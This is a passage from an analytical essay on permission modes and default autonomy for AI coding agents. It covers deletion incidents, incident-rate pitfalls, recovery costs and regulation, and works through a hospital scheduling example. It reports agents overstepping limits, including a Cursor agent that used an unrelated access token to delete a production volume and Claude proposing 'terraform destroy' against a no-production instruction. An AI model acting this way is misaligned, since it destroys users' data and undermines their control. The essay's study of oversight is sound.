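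Masad promised separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode. According to a version of Replit's documentation from after early June 2026, the agent cannot modify the production database, though it can usually read a copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live data when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. This seems better than asking before every command, because the agent can experiment freely and the user is asked for approval when live data is at risk.

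### DataTalks.Club, February 2026: the user saw the command

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, had chosen the permissive setting himself. He was using Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks, he told an interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He manages his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists the resources it controls, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on that list. Grigorev's two accounts give this sequence:

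1. He had left the state file on his old laptop, so Terraform acted as if nothing existed and began creating everything again. He noticed that it planned about 100 new resources and stopped it partway.
2. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates, to show him the list first, and not to touch production.
3. He copied over an archive from the old laptop. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, so the state file now listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
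4. Claude suggested "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots and the surrounding network.

Grigorev would almost certainly have approved the last step if prompted, since he had read the command and agreed with it. A prompt before the first step might have helped more. Claude had started creating resources while he was still wondering why there were so many, and if he had refused then, there would have been nothing to clean up. A list of what "destroy" was about to delete would also have helped. Terraform normally prints one and waits for confirmation, but *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* mentions an "auto-approve" command in its timeline, which skips that step.

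Claude's authorization is less clear than the agent's in the Replit case, because Grigorev had forbidden changes to production and then accepted a command that deleted it, without knowing that the two conflicted. He blames himself rather than Claude, and names no change that Anthropic made. In response, he took away Claude's permission to run Terraform, turned on deletion protection, and started keeping backups that Terraform doesn't control.

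An ask rule for "terraform destroy" would have been a partial safeguard at best. During the second step, Claude was already deleting resources one at a time through the cloud provider's command-line tool, which the rule would not have covered.

### Why the reports give no incident rate

In the forum thread *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, one commenter says that such incidents happen "quite rarely". The commenter may be right but gives no count of incidents, and calculating a rate would also require the number of sessions that went well. People don't open GitHub issues about those sessions. They also seldom post about dangerous commands they refused, so incident reports leave out most cases where permission prompts worked.

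Suppose 100 public reports describe serious damage, 60 from sessions without prompts and 40 from sessions in an ask-first mode. These numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Without prompts | Ask-first | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 1 million sessions ran without prompts | 24 per 100,000 sessions | 5.3 per 100,000 sessions | Without prompts, by 4.5 times |
| Four-fifths of 1 million sessions ran without prompts | 7.5 per 100,000 sessions | 20 per 100,000 sessions | Ask-first, by 2.7 times |
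| A quarter ran without prompts, but with 200 actions each instead of 20 | 1.2 per million actions | 2.7 per million actions | Ask-first, by 2.2 times |

All three rows use the same reports. The third row, which counts by action, matters because people who turn off prompts tend to hand over longer jobs, which have more steps that can go wrong. Counting by action is fairer if the same work would otherwise have taken ten short sessions. But if running without prompts leads people to attempt riskier work, the added harm is an effect of the setting, and counting by action hides it.

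The published figures invite exactly this mistake. Users had turned approvals off in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. It is tempting to conclude that running without prompts is hardly more dangerous than average. But the reports cover 13 products, mostly from an earlier period, and many describe no harm. The researchers also counted approvals being off only where they judged it a cause. (The missing flagging rates in Anthropic's comparison of sessions leave a similar gap.)

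Comparing products by their number of reports is also unreliable. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but the difference could reflect only how many people use each product and where they complain.

It is often unclear which setting was on. In the first post of the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user who had chosen to manually approve commands that weren't on an allowlist reports that Cursor kept switching back to Auto-review, and that a command it ran without asking deleted a database. Nothing in the post confirms this account. Even if it is right, someone counting incidents would have to decide whether to count this one under the setting the user chose or the one that was on.

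### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

Zhong and colleagues found that, among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. The 40% figure is probably too high for incidents in general, since someone who quickly restores a file has little reason to write about it. Still, the spread suggests that the harm from a mistake depends heavily on what the user set up beforehand.

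In the expected-cost rule, recovery lowers the harm, H. Let U be the cost of losing the data for good, R the cost of restoring it, and q the probability that a restore works. Then

H = qR + (1 − q)U.

Suppose losing a database would cost $50,000 and restoring it would cost $1,000. As before, one action in a thousand is unwanted and each prompt costs $0.50.

| Chance that a restore works | Average harm (H) | Catch rate at which a prompt breaks even |
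|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | 1% |
| 95% | $3,450 | 14.5% |
| 99% | $1,490 | 34% |

Without a backup, even a very careless user should see a prompt. With a backup that works 95% of the time, a prompt is justified only if the user catches at least 14.5% of unwanted actions, slightly more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's paid testers refused. An attentive user should still see a prompt in every row, so prompts remain useful for actions this serious even with a backup. Backups matter mostly because they still work when the user has stopped reading the prompts.

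Failed restores account for $2,500 of the $3,450, so backups are worth testing. Grigorev's old snapshots disappeared along with his database. AWS, his cloud provider, had a copy he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. He now has a script that creates a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a test query on it.

The same thing happened two months later, on 24 April 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its Cursor agent ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's host, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups. Crane restored a copy from three months earlier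 and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered the data.

Crane doesn't say which approval setting was on. An approval prompt would have shown a "volumeDelete" request with an ID, but no sign that the volume was in production. Someone who had asked for routine work on a test system might well have refused any deletion, but might also have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that only test data was at risk.

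Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, erased them immediately. Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. A delay inconveniences almost nobody, whereas a confirmation step would interrupt people every time they delete something and break scripts that delete things on purpose.

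However, a delay helps only people who notice the harm in time. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, 10% of users discovered the harm later and 8% remained unaware of it. Longer windows cover more of these cases. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a production database has 7 or 28 days of history, depending on the plan.

Separate credentials would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because a narrow credential, like a sandbox, limits the agent whatever command it tries. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. He says that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave too much access. The token's scope was therefore also a default, and Crane kept it without knowing that it allowed the token to delete data.

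Separate infrastructure adds expense and work, though sometimes only a little. Grigorev had put his two projects on shared infrastructure, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5–10 a month, the cost of 10 to 20 prompts at $0.50 each. He has since separated the projects in Terraform but kept them in one cloud account, because running two accounts seemed like too much work for one person.

For files on the user's own computer, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in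 eight. In the other three, it left the changes in the staging area, where the user could still reject them and keep the original files.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex, with its sandbox, also needed 0.4. These counts exclude the final review, when the user has to spot a deleted folder in the list of changes. Spotting one is easy in test projects of 10 to 41 lines but much harder after a day's work on a large project. In experiments, programmers often missed defects in finished code.

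About 17% of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks involved leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Snapshots can't undo a leak, so YoloFS still prompts the user before a command reads a sensitive file. The prompt includes the file's name so the user can tell what they would be exposing.

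## Who should set the default: vendor, deployer, user or regulator

Crane kept an access token without knowing that it could delete data, and Lemkin declared a code freeze that Replit's product could not enforce. Both depended on limits that another company had designed. An AI agent's limits could come from the vendor, the deployer, the user, or a regulator whose rules bind the other three. These parties know different things, and their mistakes harm different people.

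### Defaults and ceilings

A default determines where an agent starts. A ceiling determines how much autonomy anyone can give it. The two often come from different parties.

| Who sets it | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | From December 2027 at the earliest, people who oversee a high-risk AI system in the EU must be able to stop it | Vendors and deployers |
| Vendor, as a fixed limit | Claude Code's reviewer never approves sending secrets outside the organization | Anyone using auto mode |
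| Deployer | OpenAI's administrators don't let staff use full access in Codex | Staff |
| User | Claude Code users who had picked a starting mode kept it when Anthropic changed the default | That user |
| Vendor, as a default | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode | Anyone who has not chosen, and whose employer has not either |

When there are several limits on autonomy, the strictest one applies. If a vendor offers full access but a company allows nothing beyond automatic review, an employee who wants full access gets automatic review. Specific prohibitions can also remain in force in a looser mode, as Claude Code's deny rules do.

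Any other setting overrides the vendor's default, but the default applies to everyone who has not chosen a setting, including organizations. Companies on Team plans that liked Claude Code's old ask-first default but had never written it into their settings presumably got auto mode in August 2026. A deployer that agrees with a vendor's default should therefore set it explicitly.

A deployer could also lock a setting so that staff cannot make an agent ask for approval more often. There is little safety reason to do this, since a person who wants to check an action may have noticed a problem.

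### The vendor has the data and a stake in the result

Only the vendor sees how an agent behaves across many users. Anthropic, for example, can analyze hundreds of thousands of sessions and pay for large experiments, neither of which a hospital or a freelance developer can do. Someone also has to choose a default for people who never open the settings menu, and the vendor knows far more about the autonomy modes than they do.

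Vendors gain when people use agents more, and a company that charges by usage earns nothing while its agent waits for an answer. Their commercial interests don't always favor autonomy, though, because an agent that deletes a database brings bad publicity. In late October 2026, OpenAI still had Auto-review switched off by default. The more serious problem with letting vendors set the default is that outsiders can't check most of their evidence. For example, Anthropic's comparison of harm in manual and auto mode sessions depends on flagging rates that the company has not published.

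A vendor also has to pick a starting mode that will be used on both a student's homework and a company's payroll server. It can adjust the mode to what its software detects, as Codex does when it recommends read-only mode for a folder without version control, but the software can't detect who would go unpaid if the agent damaged a payroll file.

### The deployer answers for the systems at risk

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), sets out the deployer's case in the most detail. It gives each agent two scores, one for what it can do and one, from A1 to A5, for what the company allows it to do. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

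| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out one task when a person calls it | An error that the caller can correct |
| A2 | Recommend, while people act | Bad advice |
| A3 | Act under supervision, if a person approves the action or the company can reverse or contain it | An unwanted action |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of each step | A badly chosen goal or limit |
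| A5 | Make decisions under standing policies | A decision that the company should not have delegated |

Capability sets the upper bound on autonomy. Reviewers then lower the allowed level if the risk is unacceptable. An application that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned. No agent may operate above the level of accountability that the organization is prepared to accept.

ExxonMobil runs two of its agents one autonomy level below what they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run at A4, but an unsupervised repair might corrupt data that other systems depend on, so it runs at A3. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can correct the size of equipment once it is down a well.

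Both decisions depend on facts that a vendor would not have, such as which systems use the repaired data. The examples show how a deployer can reason about a ceiling, but Zheng and colleagues are describing their own company's scheme and report no outcomes, so there is no evidence here that the lower level prevented any accidents.

The accountability rule is weak when harm falls on outsiders, because a company may be willing to accept accountability for harm it never expects to pay for. It may also accept accountability on behalf of staff who had no say. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Clinicians still made the final decision, but bank staff had to explain loan refusals that software had issued, and some workers in the management group followed schedules that software had drawn up.

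Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains accountable for a decision that the system now largely makes. Their sample is small, and they did not examine permission modes. But a permission prompt could easily create the same problem by shifting blame to an employee without reducing the risk much. A manager who chooses an ask-first mode can say after an accident that an employee approved the action, even if the employee had 300 others to approve that day.

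### The user knows the task but may not bear the harm

Whether an action is overreach depends on what the user agreed to, which the user knows best. Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes in judging what the user had agreed to. Users also differ in skill and in what they have to lose, which is a good reason to let them change modes.

Users can know what they want from an agent and still fail to catch what they don't want. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than people who judged every action. Users may also ignore other people's losses. Suppose an agent is about to email a supplier a file that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing private client data. A leak would cost the user $100 and the clients $2,000. If the user catches 90% of mistakes, an approval prompt prevents $0.09 of expected harm to the user and $1.89 in total. If each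 prompt costs $0.50, a user who counts only their own loss will turn it off, although it prevents nearly four times its cost in expected harm.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a longer-term objection in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. This extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators to people who use an agent for their own work while also checking it. These users have to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences. But the agent does the work that would have kept those skills fresh, and a beginner may never acquire them.

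They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then be even more likely to approve without reading, and a vendor could mistake the rising approval rate for progress. The rise in Claude Code's approval rate during 2026 would fit this explanation, but it would also fit others.

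The evidence is stronger for lost attention than for lost skill. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The evidence on skill comes mainly from other uses of automation, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. Measuring skill loss directly would require tracking people over months as they supervise agents. Professionals may also be less affected than the argument implies, though the nuclear simulator study did not settle that.

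Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize an action in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but some users already seem to be adapting. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, which may be a better use of their attention.

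Their remedies place duties on the other parties. Developers should group related actions so that a person can judge them together, and require explicit checks before consequential steps. Deployers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and avoid choosing approvers who benefit when the agent's output is approved. They also suggest planting known errors to measure whether reviewers still catch them, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. If a person's ability to supervise depends on such arrangements, the user can't secure it by choosing a mode.

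### The regulator can protect outsiders but moves slowly

A regulator can act on behalf of people who are affected by an agent but can't change its settings, such as a client whose data it leaks. It can set a default directly, as the EU did when it required speed assistance to switch back on every time a car starts. The EU AI Act takes a less direct approach, dividing the oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is for, between the provider (roughly the vendor) and the deployer.

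- **Article 14, on design.** According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider builds the necessary measures in, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.
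- **Article 26, on use.** The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, they must report this and suspend its use.

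Neither article fixes a default autonomy level. Article 14 comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for some police, border and asylum uses. The requirement resembles an ask-first mode with two approvers, which the deployer cannot turn off. For other systems, a provider could argue that automatic review, with a stop button and a trained supervisor, matches the risk.

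According to Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog, the duties of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products covered by Annex I. The duties for the Annex III uses would have begun on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July.

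One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Anthropic, by comparison, changed Claude Code's starting modes four times in the nine weeks from 14 August 2026.

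*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) doubts that the extra time will help, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and leave this problem in place. For default settings, slow lawmaking matters less if a rule requires, for example, that a trained person can stop the system, instead of naming a particular mode. A law written in early 2026 that required Claude Code's ask-first mode by name would have needed an amendment by July, when the mode was renamed from "default" to "Manual".

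Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) cite it as an example of high-level guidance that does not specify how an agent should move between autonomy levels. This suggests, but does not prove, that the framework also sets no default autonomy level.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026. It sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility and human oversight. It concludes that no single party can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The document is a nonbinding statement of research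 priorities and practices.

### Certificates from a third party

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could then use the certificate to check, for example, whether the certified agent would wait for instructions.

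Certification would help outsiders check a vendor's claims, but each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, the certificate lapses until the certifier reviews the agent again. Feng and colleagues allow a faster review for small updates, but popular coding agents would need one almost constantly.

The proposed test also has a flaw. A person gives the agent no help in the first round and more in each later round, until the agent completes enough of its tasks. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent that has to wait for approval would correctly get a lower level, but so would an incompetent agent that never asks for approval, because both need help to finish. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that autonomy is separate from capability, and it could give a dangerous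 product a reassuring certificate.

Even an accurate certificate would set only a maximum autonomy level. A product certified for level 4 could start new users at level 1 or level 4, and the vendor would still choose the default.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

Weber and Taneja would instead start every agent at the bottom and let it advance one skill at a time. An agent first observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces drafts that take effect once a person endorses them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Once it has begun drafting, each further promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of its recent outputs that a person had to correct. The agent can advance when:

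1. the rate is lower than it was three review periods earlier
2. the rate is below a set threshold
3. enough of its outputs pass a quality score, if a reliable one exists
4. a person authorizes the promotion

Demotion, unlike promotion, needs no authorization. The system automatically moves a skill down if corrections rise above a limit or the agent encounters cases too unlike those it has seen. This is the best feature of the proposal, because a mistaken promotion could do much more harm than a mistaken demotion, which wastes some time.

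The correction rate is a risky measure of competence because it also falls when the reviewer misses more mistakes. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its outputs and a careful reviewer catches 90% of them, for a correction rate of 9%. If the reviewer tires and catches only 14%, the correction rate falls to 1.4%. With a threshold of 2%, the agent would then meet both conditions on corrections, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Weber and Taneja recognize this danger and recommend occasionally planting errors to check the reviewer. Read literally, their first condition would also prevent an agent that has never needed a correction from advancing, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

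Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, which is developing the system. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model scored the quality of the agent's drafts. The pilot did not test whether promotions and demotions happen at the right time.

### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) summarizes their argument that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and that a partly autonomous agent under meaningful human oversight offers a better balance of risk and benefit. Under this view, the vendor, deployer and user could still choose any level except the highest.

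The argument is most persuasive for agents that can do irreversible things to people who never agreed to it. The claim that risk always rises with autonomy is harder to accept, because in Anthropic's experiment the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people asked to approve each one. The argument therefore depends mostly on what counts as "meaningful," and a permission prompt often doesn't.

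Safin and Balta think some highly autonomous agents can work even under strict rules. They give the example of an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal dashboard, but can only read outside sources and can't change any official record. A ban on level 5 would forbid that agent but permit one that deletes records whenever an official clicks "approve" without paying attention. It would be better to ban irreversible actions taken without human involvement.

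### A hospital's scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital deploys an agent that books, moves and cancels outpatient appointments. It makes 400 changes a day, of which 20 involve urgent referrals, such as for suspected cancer. One change in 200 is wrong. Each mistake costs the hospital $10 to fix. It also costs a routine patient $50 for a wasted trip, or an urgent patient an average of $20,000 because the diagnosis may come late. A booking clerk spends half a minute, worth $0.50, answering each prompt and catches 90% of the mistakes. These figures are invented.

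| Type of change | Harm that one prompt prevents, counting only the hospital's cost | Counting the patient's harm as well |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | $0.05 | $0.27 |
| Urgent | $0.05 | $90 |

A hospital that counted only its own costs would never have the agent ask the clerk, while one that also counted harm to patients would have it ask about the 20 urgent changes and make the rest without asking. The urgent prompts would be worth their cost even if the clerk caught only 14% of mistakes, since each would still prevent about $14 of harm.

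Asking the clerk about all 400 changes would take more than three hours a day and could easily make things worse. The agent gets an urgent change wrong about once every ten days. A clerk who catches 90% of these errors would let one through about every 100 days. If the extra prompts lowered the catch rate to 60%, one would get through about every 25 days.

The vendor could measure the overall error rate better than the hospital could, but it could not know which of the hospital's referral codes mean suspected cancer. Automatic review might not help much either, because a check for overreach would only find an agent moving an appointment, as the hospital told it to. The clerk may recognize a problem in a particular case, but may also have a queue to clear, and will probably have to explain the delay to the patient.

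The hospital is therefore the best of the four to set this default. It knows the referral codes and can have ordinary software enforce the rule. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the hospital might allow A3 for routine changes and A2 for urgent ones, where the agent would only suggest a new date and a clerk would enter it. Clerks should be able to make the agent ask more often, but not less often.

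Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of pause. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, while an escalation depends on the agent recognizing that it needs help. Urgent referrals need a checkpoint, since an agent that misreads the urgency won't know to ask. For routine changes, the hospital could use what they call write staging. The agent would enter each change as pending, and the hospital would confirm the day's changes in one batch before notifying any patients. Until then, a mistake would take almost no effort to undo.

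The agent could earn autonomy much faster for routine changes than for urgent ones. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 200, the hospital would need about 600 changes in a row without a mistake. The agent makes that many routine changes in under two days but would need 30 days to make as many urgent ones, and the result is reliable only if the reviewer catches every error. A certificate from an outside body would show how independently the agent had behaved in testing, but not whether it understands the hospital's referral codes.

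The hospital has too little incentive to prevent scheduling errors, because it pays $10 for a mistake that costs an urgent patient $20,000, and the patient may never learn that software moved the appointment. Professional duties and the threat of lawsuits strengthen that incentive somewhat. A regulator could strengthen it further by requiring hospitals to record and report harmful scheduling errors, as US carmakers must report certain crashes.

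The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may not cover an agent that schedules medical appointments. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. It also includes software that determines who is eligible for preventive screening or who gets scarce hours of home care. It does not list ordinary appointment booking. An agent that only fills free slots is probably not high-risk, while one that ranks patients for scarce slots looks much closer to the listed examples. If the scheduler is not high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it, even though its errors could delay a diagnosis.

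Under draft guidelines that the Commission presented in May 2026, a whole system counts as high-risk if one of its modules has a high-risk use, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. So a hospital that added emergency triage to its scheduling agent would bring the scheduling under the Act too. Under the draft, human involvement also has no effect on the classification, according to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, so the hospital could not escape the Act's high-risk duties by choosing an ask-first mode. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

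Whatever the law requires, the hospital would have to keep its clerks able to do the job themselves. They could book appointments by hand one morning a week, and the hospital could test them with planted errors in a copy of the system that holds no real patients. Someone would also have to check a daily list of urgent referrals that still have no date, because a referral the agent overlooks creates no action to approve and so triggers no prompt in any permission mode.
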